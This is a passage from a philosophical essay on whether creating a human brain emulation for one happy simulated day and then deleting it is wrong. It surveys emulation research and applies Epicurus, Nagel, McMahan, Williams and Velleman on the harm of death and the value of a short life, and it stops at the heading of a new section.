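# Is it wrong to create a brain emulation that lives one happy simulated day and is then shut down?

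## The case, its assumptions and the three options

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain, or of a kind of brain, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. If somebody does, and if some widely held views of consciousness are right, the model will have experiences, such as seeing a room, remembering a tune or enjoying breakfast. It will also be a file on a computer, so whoever controls the computer can run it for a day and then erase it.

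In the one-day case, someone starts a brain emulation, lets it live one happy day in a simulated world and then shuts it down painlessly. The emulation does not see the end coming, and the creator keeps no copy. The emulation has a happy day that it would otherwise never have had, and it feels no pain. But it is also somebody who could have lived for decades, and its creator ends that life after one day. Judging whether the creator did anything wrong requires both the ethics of killing and the ethics of bringing people into existence, and philosophers have settled neither.

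### From scan to running model

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg describes brain emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain at some resolution, building a software model of its physiology and running that model on suitable hardware. The model must be so faithful that, when it runs, its internal causal structure is essentially the same as the brain's. The publisher's notice of the paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014), reprints this description.

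That last condition separates an emulation from an imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "simulation" if it gives the right outputs by whatever means, and an "emulation" if it gives them for the same underlying reasons as the brain. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write just as the diarist did. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory itself or report that there was none.

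In practice, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After it dies, they cut its brain into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. AI software does most of the work of tracing the wiring in the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers then fit a model of the neurons to the map and the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated body.

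### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its first connectome in 1986. Four decades later, nobody has fully emulated it. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the neurons and drives a virtual body with 96 muscles. The only behaviour it reproduces is crawling in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the animal relies on heavily.

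Work on fruit flies has moved faster. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest map so far by number of neurons. Six months earlier, the start-up Eon Systems had connected an existing model of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to a virtual body that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the brain model gets a lot of help. A handful of output neurons steer ready-made controllers that had learned to walk by imitating real flies, and the team set the link between the neurons and the controllers by hand. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

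The male fly map prompted many online stunts in which "fly brains" played video games, and some onlookers worried that people were torturing a virtual animal. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not each connection's delay or exact strength, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these, take them from the literature or fit them.

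Only part of the mouse brain has been mapped. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reported in November 2025 that a Japanese supercomputer had run a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse, and Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step".

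A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and nobody can map it yet. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they ever come. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by someone who spent a year on the subject, gives a more optimistic estimate, with the first one arriving within the next few decades. On either estimate, the one-day case is still a thought experiment.

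An emulation's speed is separate from its fidelity. Bradley and Saad mention a human-scale model of the cerebellum that ran 600 times more slowly than the activity it modelled. At that speed, an emulation would need close to twenty months of computing to live through one day, while a faster machine might take an hour. A "subjective day" here means a day as the emulation experiences it, however long the computer takes.

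### What the case takes for granted

The largest assumption is that the emulation is conscious. Laboratory progress does not establish this, because a model could match a brain's causal workings at the chosen level of detail without showing whether it feels anything. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's list of the philosophical assumptions behind emulation, which include physicalism (the mind is wholly physical), functionalism (a state is a pain or a memory because of the part it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of) and "non-organicism" (roughly, a mind does not need living tissue).

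Eric Mandelbaum, whose 2022 critique Chomanski reports, doubts the last two. Consciousness might depend on the way neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back, or on some other feature of the brain's hardware. A neuron-by-neuron copy could then leave out whatever produces consciousness, and one would have to copy much finer detail to have a chance of producing experience. Chomanski does not try to settle the dispute, and in the one-day case the emulation is conscious by assumption. If it were not, nobody would have a happy day or die, and little of the moral question would remain.

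The case also stipulates an adult human mind. The emulation can talk, reflect and make plans for tomorrow, as a newborn or a mouse cannot, and several theories of why death is bad give weight to abilities like these. Bradley and Saad's invented emulation, Emma, is a useful picture of how such a mind might come about. Her makers combine the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so there is no single person whose mind she continues. (Emma's story is otherwise much grimmer than the one-day case. Her creators confine her, watch her and rewrite her goals.)

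The day is happy by stipulation, and the ending is painless and unexpected. In *Uploading the Mind*, a 2014 Live Science interview, Sandberg said that death is usually bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it is always "the irreversible stopping of experience and identity". The one-day case removes the suffering and dread but keeps the irreversible stop. Anyone who still thinks the ending is wrong has to object to the stop itself or to how the creator treats the emulation by causing it.

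Whether stopping an emulation is irreversible depends on what the creator does with the file, so the phrase "switch it off" is too vague. Pausing the emulation halts it with its state intact. If the creator resumes it a week later, it continues mid-thought and has no experience of the gap. Saving it stores that state for a possible restart, and deleting it destroys the state for good. The creator can also copy the state and run the copy alongside the original. The two will then have different experiences and grow less alike. None of this requires the emulation's agreement. In another passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg says that anybody with access to the system can erase or change the emulation's software and mental states.

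In the one-day case, "shut down" means that the creator deletes both the emulation and the file from which it started, because anyone who held that file could start the same mind again. The case rules out surviving copies because one might change the verdict. A passage in *Suppose it were possible to “upload” a human brain to a computer* treats deleting the last copy of a brain as an irreplaceable loss, and deleting one copy among several as at worst something like damage to property. Not everyone would agree about the spare copies, but that disagreement doesn't affect this case because no copies remain.

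### Three options and two comparisons

Before anything runs, the creator has three options. The table lists each option with the emulation's lifetime wellbeing, meaning how good its whole life is for it. One happy day counts as 1 unit.

| Option | What the creator does | Lifetime wellbeing of the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | Does not start the emulation | None: there is nobody to have a level |
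| One day | Starts it and deletes it after one happy day | 1 |
| Keep running | Starts it and lets it go on living | 10,000 |

Ten thousand days is a little over 27 years. The figure is arbitrary, and any number far larger than 1 would work in the arguments. The numbers include only the emulation's wellbeing, and leave out the cost of electricity, other uses of the hardware and any effect on third parties.

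Under Never run, the emulation has no level of wellbeing because it never exists. An entry of 0 would mean that it existed and that its life contained, on balance, neither good nor bad. We can still say that Never run adds 0 to the total wellbeing in the world, because that describes a sum rather than how well anyone's life goes.

Judging whether One day is wrong involves comparing it with both other options. Compared with Never run alone, it adds one happy day to the world and leaves nobody else worse off, so it is hard to identify a victim. Compared with Keep running alone, it is hard to defend, because it deprives someone of 9,999 happy days. Much of the disagreement about cases like this one comes from treating one of the two comparisons as the whole question.

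In the morning, the creator can still choose any of the three options. By the evening, Never run is no longer possible because the emulation exists, and the creator can only delete it or let it continue. A creator who then defends deletion by saying "it is better off than if I had never started it" is comparing deletion with an option that is no longer available. A decision made in the morning may still justify the deletion at night, but the creator would need to argue for that.

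People who agree on every number in the table, and so on how the three options rank, might still disagree about whether the creator acted wrongly. Suppose One day is better than Never run and worse than Keep running. Some may conclude that the creator acted wrongly by passing over an option that was much better for the person they created. Others may reply that the creator was free to make nobody at all, and can hardly be at fault for doing something better than that.

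Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Two of its positions bear directly on the ranking. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it, so 10,000 beats 1, and 1 beats 0. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how an outcome affects people, so a creator who declines to make a happy person wrongs nobody. That removes any complaint against Never run, but not the complaint against deletion, because once the emulation is running, it is somebody the creator can affect.

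### Where the question came from

Versions of the problem predate Sandberg's paper. In *Value of a Computational Process?*, the blogger jefftk (2012) imagined a person who survives an accident as an emulation, cuts off all contact with the world and lives contentedly alone. Somebody then proposes to switch the emulation off and use the hardware for something else, since no one would know the difference. jefftk thought this wrong, and inferred that the running process has value for its own sake. The hermit, who has a long past, already exists, so the example raises only the comparison with Keep running and not the question of whether to create anyone.

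Sandberg, who had worked as a computational neuroscientist, traced the worry to an evening at the office when he turned off the computer, realised he was also deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He told Live Science he decided he hadn't, because the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was stepping on, but he thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about. His 2014 paper turned this worry into a list of problems for researchers, including when and how it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what it means to kill one version while others keep running.

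Sandberg proposed a "principle of analogy" for emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. The rule, as quoted in BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original system and to treat it accordingly. For example, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He took a similar view of human emulations in the interview, saying that even people who doubt that emulations feel anything had better assume that they do.

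The rule applies to an emulation whatever standards already apply to the original. Laboratories routinely kill mice by painless methods, so by analogy they could do the same to an emulated mouse. Nobody may kill a healthy adult human, even painlessly and after a happy day, so by analogy nobody may delete a healthy human emulation that could go on living. The analogy therefore gives a firm answer to the comparison with Keep running. It offers little help with the other comparison, because nobody has ever been able to make an adult human for a day, and so there is no established practice to carry over.

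Even the firm answer rests on our confidence that killing a human adult is wrong, and it does not explain why. The explanation matters because a human adult who dies in the night has usually had decades of life, with relationships and projects, while the emulation has had a single day.

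## Whether being shut down harms the emulation

The deletion is painless and unexpected, so it cannot harm the emulation through pain or fear. Philosophers have disagreed for over two thousand years about whether a death without either can still be bad for the one who dies.

### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought that death could not harm the person who dies. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he advised his reader to get used to the idea that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and death removes all awareness. Its best-known line adds that death is absent for as long as we exist, and that once it arrives we no longer do. The letter survives in *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives.

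The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) lays out Epicurus's argument step by step. Epicurus was a hedonist, so he held that only pleasant experiences are good for us in themselves and only painful ones are bad in themselves. A death is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself. Something can also be bad because of what it leads to, as a fall is bad because of the pain that follows, but death leads to no experiences because the person no longer exists. If those are the only two ways for something to be bad for us, death is not bad for the person who dies.

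Epicurus's claim that death does not harm the person who dies still allows that a painful process of dying can be bad. The emulation goes through no such process, so his claim holds for its shutdown if it holds for any death.

The weakest step is the claim that an event can be bad for us only by leading to something bad, because an event can also be bad by preventing something good. If a doctor sedates you by mistake and you sleep through your daughter's wedding, the sedation was bad for you even if you wake up feeling fine. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He has a carer and doesn't mind his condition. Most people would still call the injury a disaster for him because of the man he was and the life he could have had.

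An Epicurean may answer that the injured man still exists, whereas the deleted emulation does not. Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), tests whether this difference matters. A man is on holiday on a remote island when, on Friday, his life's work collapses at home. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. If the collapse was a misfortune for him even though he never heard about it, it is hard to believe that it would have been no misfortune at all had it happened just after his death instead of just before. McMahan concludes that a person must exist at the time to suffer toothache and most other evils, but that philosophers have no good reason to extend this requirement to death.

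Present-day defenders of Epicurus can deny that the collapse harmed the man, since he never felt it. *Death does not harm the one who dies* rejects comparing a death with the life that would have followed, on the ground that a principle about harm cannot simply be applied to someone who no longer exists.

McMahan also has a fallback argument for readers who agree with Epicurus that death is not bad for the person who dies. Continuing to live can still be good for that person, and a death that prevents this good is regrettable. A creator who accepts Epicurus's argument would therefore still have a reason to leave the computer on. However, McMahan says that death would then be bad in the same way as it is bad when someone who would have had a good life never comes into existence. Deleting the emulation at night would be the same kind of loss as never starting it, but most people think that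 deleting it is worse.

### When the harm occurs

If deletion harms the emulation, it seems fair to ask when the harm occurs. Suppose the creator deletes it at midnight on Monday, and it would otherwise have spent Tuesday painting.

If the emulation is shut down on Monday, one view is that this harms it on Tuesday, when it would have been enjoying itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Neil Feit and Ben Bradley. But to be worse off on Tuesday, the emulation would need some level of wellbeing that day, even if that level were zero. A deleted emulation, like a bag of concrete, has no level of wellbeing at all.

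On George Pitcher's view, the shutdown harms the emulation while it is still running. If it spends the day wanting to finish a painting and never will, it already has a desire that will fail, and is worse off for that while it paints. This would make the happy day a little less good than it feels. David Velleman objects that how well someone is doing at a given time does not depend on what happens later.

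Fred Feldman avoids the problem by denying that the harm has to occur at a particular time. On his view, to call a death bad for someone is to compare the whole life they had with the longer one they would have had. If the comparison is true, it is true at all times, just as 6 is always less than 7. This seems the best answer for the emulation. We can see that a life of one happy day contains less happiness than a life of 10,000 such days without identifying a time when the emulation is badly off.

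It also explains why a pause is harmless. Nagel points out that people would not pity someone who spent three hundred years frozen and then woke up to live out a normal span, so they must object to losing life rather than to time spent not living. A week's pause likewise leaves the emulation with all its remaining days, which deletion would take away.

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that since nobody minds the time before their birth, nobody should mind the time after their death. Nagel replied that a late birth deprives nobody of anything, because anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. This reply works less well for an emulation, since the creator could have started the same file a week sooner. A better reply, also in the Stanford encyclopedia, is that we make plans only for the future, so an early shutdown interrupts what the emulation is doing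 in a way that a later start would not have.

### The size of the loss

The view that death is bad because of the good life it prevents is called the deprivation account. Nagel gave it its modern form, and Feldman and Ben Bradley made it more exact. Bergström (2014) sets out Feldman's starting point, which is to take a "possible world", a complete way that things might go, and add up everything in it that is good for a person, minus everything that is bad. The cost of a death is then a subtraction:

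loss = wellbeing in the life that would have been lived − wellbeing in the life actually lived

For the emulation, this is 10,000 − 1 = 9,999 happy days.

Both figures are net of anything bad, so the account does not make every death a harm. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have had 25 good years and then five years of suffering, her death is bad for her. If she would have had 25 bad years and then five good ones, it may be good for her. An emulation that faced years of misery might therefore lose nothing by being deleted. Bradley and Saad think this may be the best defence Emma's makers have for destroying so many of her copies, given how they treat the ones they keep. But the makers can use it only by admitting that the treatment is terrible. The defence does not apply to the one-day case, because the emulation's future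 would have been happy.

The loss may be far larger than 9,999. Bradley and Saad remark that if Emma were otherwise well treated, death would probably be much worse for her than for a typical human, because a digital mind might live indefinitely or be able to enjoy more. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen imagine a person who never ages but has the same chance of dying each year as an American of about 30, which was 0.13% in 2019. That person could expect to live about 770 years, or some 281,000 days. An emulation would face different risks, and if its chance of dying were one in a million each year, its life expectancy would be a million years.

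The emulation's loss is not necessarily infinite, even though we can imagine software running forever. McMahan argues that the right comparison is with what would in fact have happened without the shutdown. Someone has to pay for the electricity, so the creator might not have run the emulation indefinitely. If the creator would have kept it going for only another 27 years, it lost 27 years.

So much extra life might not stay good. Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably boring, because a person would eventually run out of things to live for. Several philosophers, including Nagel, disagree. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention Larry Temkin, who has listened to his favourite rock records so often that they no longer give him much pleasure, and suggest that he try some new music. Williams's worry is also about very long lives. He thought that a premature death could be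 a misfortune, and one day is too short for the emulation to get bored in the way he described.

### If the computer was going off at midnight anyway

Applying the formula requires specifying what would have happened if the creator had not deleted the emulation. Suppose the creator deletes it at 11 p.m., and a power cut would have destroyed it at midnight. Deletion then seems to deprive it of only one hour, or about 0.04 of a happy day. A creator might try to excuse any deletion this way, by setting a timer to wipe the machine at midnight and then pointing out that the emulation was about to end anyway.

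Two of McMahan's stories help here. In one, a bus kills two men. Schmoe had just turned 30 and was in good health. Joe was six months younger, but an autopsy finds that he had a disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan thinks that Joe lost much less than Schmoe, and that a bystander who could have saved only one of them should have saved Schmoe. In the other story, a soldier named Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, a second soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer a few seconds later. Yet nobody would say that the officer lost only a few seconds of life.

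According to McMahan, the cases differ because Ivan's bullet and Boris's bullet belong to the same chain of causes, the battle, while the bus and the disease are unrelated. To judge a death overall, he proposes asking how long the person would have lived if the whole chain of causes that led to it were removed. The officer would have had a long life ahead of him without the battle, while Joe would have lived another two months if the bus hadn't hit him.

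If an unrelated power cut would have ended the emulation an hour later, the emulation is in Joe's position, and the deletion deprives it of only that hour. Having no future is still a great misfortune for it, but that misfortune results from the deletion and the power cut together, not from either alone. If a timer set by the creator would have ended it instead, the emulation is in the officer's position. The timer and the deletion are parts of one plan, and without that plan the emulation would have had its 9,999 days.

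The plan to shut the emulation down may also be the reason it exists. If we imagine that the whole project never happened, the emulation never exists, so it has no other life to compare with the short one. McMahan discusses a similar problem using the case of Genette, a woman who dies young of an incurable genetic condition. Anyone born without the condition would have been someone else, so Genette could not have existed without it. He offers three possible responses without choosing between them. We could accept that her death was no misfortune, since she had the longest life she could have had. We could compare her with the healthy woman who would have been most like her. Or we could imagine that she had the condition but it did not kill her, even if this would break the laws of nature.

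The emulation is in a much better position than Genette because it could live on without breaking any law of nature. The project could go exactly as it did until late on Monday, when somebody could cancel the timer.

The creator should make the same comparison when deciding whether to shut the emulation down. McMahan notes that doctors deciding whether to prevent a dying patient's haemorrhage should ask what his life would be like if they prevented it, not how he would have fared without cancer. A creator at 11 p.m. should likewise ask what can still be done. If cancelling the timer would give the emulation 27 more years, those years are at stake. When the outcome is uncertain, McMahan suggests weighting the lost goods by their probability. If there was a 30% chance that an unavoidable power cut would have ended the run anyway, the expected loss is about 70% of 9,999 happy days, or roughly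 7,000.

If the emulation was going to end anyway, shutting it down is a small loss only when the other ending was outside the creator's control. Even if the loss is small, the killing may still be wrong. In a later essay, *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan says it would be seriously wrong to kill someone who has one day left and will spend it lying in bed. He bases this on the respect owed to a person, or on their rights, rather than on the value of the lost day.

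### Whether a being built to last a day can die too soon

People usually call a death premature when it comes well before the normal time. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and only Keats's death is generally thought tragic. Nagel asks whether any limit that is normal for a whole species can count as a misfortune. Blindness, for example, is not a misfortune for a mole. If emulations of this kind always lasted a day, perhaps ending after a day would not be a misfortune for them either.

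The Stanford encyclopedia describes a related worry. My life would be better if I were a genius, so the subtraction used above would count my not being one as a very large loss, but it sounds odd to say that this harms me. Kai Draper thinks Feldman makes a common mistake when he argues from a formula of this sort that death is often a misfortune. According to the encyclopedia, Draper suggests that missing out on something good is harmless when there was hardly any chance of getting it.

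Neither point helps the creator much. An emulation of a human brain can run for longer than a day, and it will keep living if the creator does nothing, so its continued life is not a remote possibility like winning the lottery. The comparison with the mole would better suit a mind whose model always breaks down after 24 hours, whatever anyone tries. That mind could not have lived longer, and its position would be close to Genette's.

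McMahan also distinguishes how much someone has lost from how much we should pity them. Someone who longs to explore distant parts of the universe, and cannot, does suffer a misfortune, but we don't pity them, because no human can expect to do it. What is normal affects our pity, but McMahan denies that it determines the size of the loss, because if we measured each death against the normal lifespan, death could never be bad for anyone who had already passed it. If one-day emulations were common, we might pity them less, but each would still lose the same 9,999 days.

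The emulation itself would have no sense of a limit. Nagel observes that, from the inside, a person's future seems open-ended, whatever the statistics on human lifespans. An adult emulation that wakes with a human being's outlook will expect a tomorrow in the same way. (Whether a builder may fix a lifespan in advance is a separate matter, which belongs with plans and consent.)

### How strongly the emulation is linked to its later self

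The simple subtraction counts a happy day 27 years from now as heavily as a happy day tomorrow. McMahan thinks this leads to a mistake about the very young. If the harm of death is just the amount of good life lost, the worst time to die is right after one begins to exist. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan finds it hard to believe that a 28-week-old fetus would lose more by dying than a teenager would, as this view implies. The emulation is only a day old, so whatever reduces the loss for a fetus might reduce it for the emulation too.

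McMahan's alternative is the time-relative interest account. It builds on Derek Parfit's argument that your self-interested reason to care about your future comes from the mental links between you now and that future person, rather than from the fact that the person will be you. For example, you will remember today, carry out intentions you have now, and keep many of your beliefs and traits. These links come in degrees. On this account, how bad death is for the individual who dies depends mainly on how much good life is lost and how strongly that individual would have been linked to the self who enjoyed it.

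One way to calculate this is to give each lost day a strength between 0 and 1, multiply the day's value by that strength, and add up the results. McMahan gives no numbers, so those in the table are only illustrations. The table shows three emulations, each deleted after one day although it could have run for 10,000 days.

| Emulation | Days lost | Value of each day | Average strength of the links | Loss, in happy days |
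|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 9,999 | 1 | 0.9 | about 9,000 |
| Infant human, which would have grown up | 9,999 | 1 | 0.05 | about 500 |
| Mouse | 9,999 | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 40 |

For the adult, the strength starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.8 over the 27 years, as memories fade and interests change. The infant has almost no intentions to carry forward and will remember nothing of its first day, so it has almost no psychological connection to the adult it would have become.

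The mouse's figure is low for two reasons that McMahan (2008) gives for animals in general in *Eating animals the nice way*. Animals' lives lack some goods of human life, such as achievement and deep personal relationships, and animals are only weakly linked to their future selves because they cannot think beyond the immediate future. The figure is still above zero. McMahan points out that people put pets through painful treatment to save the pets' lives, which would make no sense if an animal's future counted for nothing.

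About nine tenths of the adult emulation's loss still counts, even though all three are the same age. Age matters in McMahan's account only because very young minds are usually undeveloped, and this emulation starts with an adult's memories, character and habits of thought. At midnight it could remember the morning and have an appointment on Wednesday. Its childhood memories could be false, or come from thousands of different people, as Emma's would, without reducing the loss, because the links that count are between the emulation at the moment of deletion and the later self it would have become.

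This result could change because McMahan thinks two mental states are linked in the relevant way only if they are states of the same working brain matter. On his view, if someone destroyed his body and made a perfect replica at the same moment, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. Taken literally, the condition would give an emulation no links to its future, since it has no brain matter, and its loss from being shut down would be zero. It seems wrong to draw that conclusion from a rule about creatures with brains. An emulation that runs without a break on one computer has a continuous physical basis, so it might meet an equivalent condition. This is less clear for an emulation that moves between computers. Parfit at first did not require the links to have any particular kind of cause, so on that view the hardware would make no difference. Someone who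 accepts that a computer model can be conscious will probably find it easier to agree with Parfit, though the two claims are separate.

The choice of links also affects how much a very long future is worth. Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish direct connections, such as remembering today, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of connections from each period to the next. They suspect that a long-running emulation would gradually drop its old memories to make room for more useful knowledge. If only direct connections count, and these weaken at the rate used for the adult in the table, they reach zero after 50,000 days, or about 137 years. The loss then cannot exceed 25,000 happy days, however long the emulation might have run. If continuity is enough, all 281,000 days of the 770-year life could count. Bradley and Saad's remark about very long lives is much stronger if continuity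 is enough, but either way the emulation could lose more than a human who dies with 27 years to go.

Critics have attacked the account mostly over infants. Suppose a baby will die at one month unless it gets a treatment that would let it live to 35. Almost everyone would treat the baby, yet on McMahan's account death at 35 is the greater misfortune. McMahan replies that these judgements are about different things. The treatment makes the baby's life as a whole far better, but at one month the baby has only a weak stake in the years ahead. John Broome objects that a person's interests at different times could then conflict, so that doing what they ought to do now would frustrate what they ought to do later. McMahan accepts this and thinks people sometimes reasonably act this way. In an example of Parfit's, a young Russian socialist signs away the estates he will inherit because he fears he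 will later want to keep them.

This dispute greatly affects how we judge the emulated infant's loss, which is 9,999 if we look at its whole life and 500 if we look at its interests on the day. For the adult, the two figures are close, so the case against deleting it doesn't depend on which view is right.

### Plans for tomorrow

Bernard Williams offered a different explanation of why death is bad, based on what people want. He distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from desires that are not. A woman who would rather die may still want to be fed and clothed for as long as she lives, but that desire gives her no reason to stay alive. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life wants it whether or not he is there, and since he can help her if he lives, the desire gives him a reason to go on living. Williams called desires like the father's categorical. He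 thought that they give life its meaning, and that death is a misfortune when it comes early enough to thwart them.

An adult emulation could have many such desires after a single day. It might have begun a song it wants to finish, or made a friend in the simulated world whom it wants to help. Deletion would leave these desires unfulfilled, even if the emulation didn't know about it. McMahan thinks that death is worse when it makes earlier efforts and sacrifices pointless. An emulation that remembers ten years of medical training would feel that it had invested those years, but someone else did the studying, so the emulation would lose only one day of its own effort.

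Suppose the creator anticipates this and designs an emulation with no categorical desires. It enjoys its breakfast and its walk, and it would like another walk if it is around tomorrow, but nothing makes it want to be around. If death were bad only because it frustrates desires, deleting this emulation would not harm it.

In his 1988 article, McMahan found it implausible that desires explain all of the harm of death, and he returned to how much they can explain in *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (1992). Steven Luper gives a reason for doubt in the Stanford encyclopedia, where he discusses people who try to make themselves safe from death by giving up every desire it could defeat. He objects that death also prevents us from forming and satisfying new desires. The carefree emulation might have discovered chess in its second week and loved it for twenty years, and deletion takes those years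 from it even though it never wanted them.

A person who gives up every long-term aim in order to lose less by dying also gets less out of living. Similarly, an emulation designed without such aims loses less by being shut down, but partly because a longer life would have been less good for it.

On the time-relative account, designing the adult emulation without long-term plans does lower its loss, because intentions are among the links between present and future selves. Suppose that removing them halves the average strength of the adult's links, from 0.9 to 0.45. Its loss from deletion would still be about 4,500 happy days, more than a hundred times the loss for the mouse, which also has no long-term plans.

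## Whether a one-day life can be good for the one who lives it

Deletion deprives the emulation of thousands of days that it would have enjoyed. If somebody objects that the emulation should never have run, the creator may reply that it still had one happy day. This defence relies on two claims that philosophers dispute: that a single happy day makes a good life, and that having such a life is better for the emulation than never existing.

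### The day under three theories of wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. These disagree about how good the day is for the emulation, because the emulation remembers years it did not live and has plans it will not finish.

According to hedonism, the theory behind Epicurus's argument, the day is very good for the emulation, because only the balance of pleasure over pain counts (Crisp 2016, *Theories of Well-being*). The emulation may spend ten minutes smiling at the memory of a wedding it never had, but the pleasure is real and counts in full. Its unfinished plans don't make the day worse, because it never learns that they went unfinished. A hedonist would score the day as 1, the same as a human being's happy day.

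On desire theories, a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want, so the result depends on which desires count. Some versions count a desire only if the person has it at the time it is satisfied. The day again does well on these versions, because the emulation wants coffee and gets it. Other versions include desires about the future. Suppose the emulation has 40 desires that the day satisfies and 20 long-term plans that deletion defeats, all equally strong. If a defeated desire counts for nothing, the total is 40. If it counts against the life as much as a satisfied one counts in favour, the total is 20. With 50 long-term plans it would be −10, and a day that felt happy throughout would have been bad for the emulation. The false memories make this worse, because the emulation may long to see a sister who doesn't exist, and more running time wouldn't satisfy that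 desire.

Objective list theories say that several things are good for us whether or not we want them. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives the usual list as pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. The emulation has plenty of pleasure but little of the other goods. It remembers a friend of thirty years, but that friend, if real, has never met it. A day is long enough to finish a crossword but too short for significant achievements such as raising a child or learning a trade. The emulation may know a lot of chemistry, but it is wrong about its own past and doesn't know that its creator will delete it that night.

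Lacking a good does not make a life bad, though. On a list theory, the day still has positive value unless the list also includes evils, such as being deceived about who you are. The creator could remove part of the deception by telling the emulation what it is. Even so, a list theorist would probably rate this day below a happy day in the middle of a human life, when the same walk might be with an old friend.

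### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) gives a reason to doubt that a good day is the same thing as a good life, even for an emulation that lives only one day. Suppose one life begins in hardship and climbs towards success and a peaceful retirement, while another begins with a blissful childhood and slides into a miserable old age. Most people would think the first life better, even if both contained the same total of momentary wellbeing.

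Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not that late happiness simply counts for more. A politician who has spent years out of power may finally win high office, or may win the lottery and retire. Both could make the politician equally well off from day to day, but only the election would make the years of struggle worthwhile. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage may help the couple make that marriage a happy one, or may be wasted if happiness comes only with a second marriage. If this is right, we can't calculate the value of a life from how good each moment was, even if we give some periods more weight, because we also need to know what happened.

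A person has two kinds of interest, one in faring well at each moment and another in having a good life. According to Velleman, both are real, and neither automatically overrides the other.

The emulation's happy moments are therefore good for it, but its life may not be. Suppose it remembers practising a sonata for years, and today it plays the piece properly for the first time. This feels like a reward for hard work, but the emulation did none of the work, so its success is closer to the lottery win than to the election. It is then shut down with most of what it cared about unfinished. Velleman thinks that an early death can spoil a person's life story, and that some events in a life story may be so bad that no amount of momentary happiness makes up for them. But he does not say that every short life is a bad story. An emulation that sets out in the morning to climb a hill, and watches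 the sunset from the top, has at least finished what it set out to do.

He allows an exception for a life spent entirely semiconscious and inactive. Such a life would have virtually no story, so it would be only as good as the sum of its moments. A creator could use this exception by making a drowsy, contented emulation, but its life would avoid having a bad story only because it had hardly any story.

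Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care about having two good hours rather than one. He concludes that its good moments don't add up to lifetime wellbeing and that death cannot harm it. On this view, an emulated cow would have a series of good moments on its one day but no lifetime wellbeing, so the score of 1 would have no meaning. On McMahan's account, by contrast, even a mouse has some stake in its future.

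Richard Kraut rejects Velleman's view in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*. For Kraut, the value of a whole life is the good in it minus the bad, and its story matters only when it affects the person's experience. The emulation never experiences the interruption, so on his account the abrupt ending does not reduce the value of its day. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) also makes the value of a life depend solely on the value of its moments. King is closer to Velleman and, in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, treats the two as separate assessments.

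Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible that a life is better if it slopes upwards, and asks what would explain this. If the slope itself matters, the emulation's day of even happiness is flat, and there is nothing wrong with that. If an upward slope is good because it usually means that someone's efforts achieved something, the emulation's unfinished projects count against its life. But this falls far short of showing that its life was worse than nothing, and Velleman's argument doesn't show that either.

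### Haydn and the oyster

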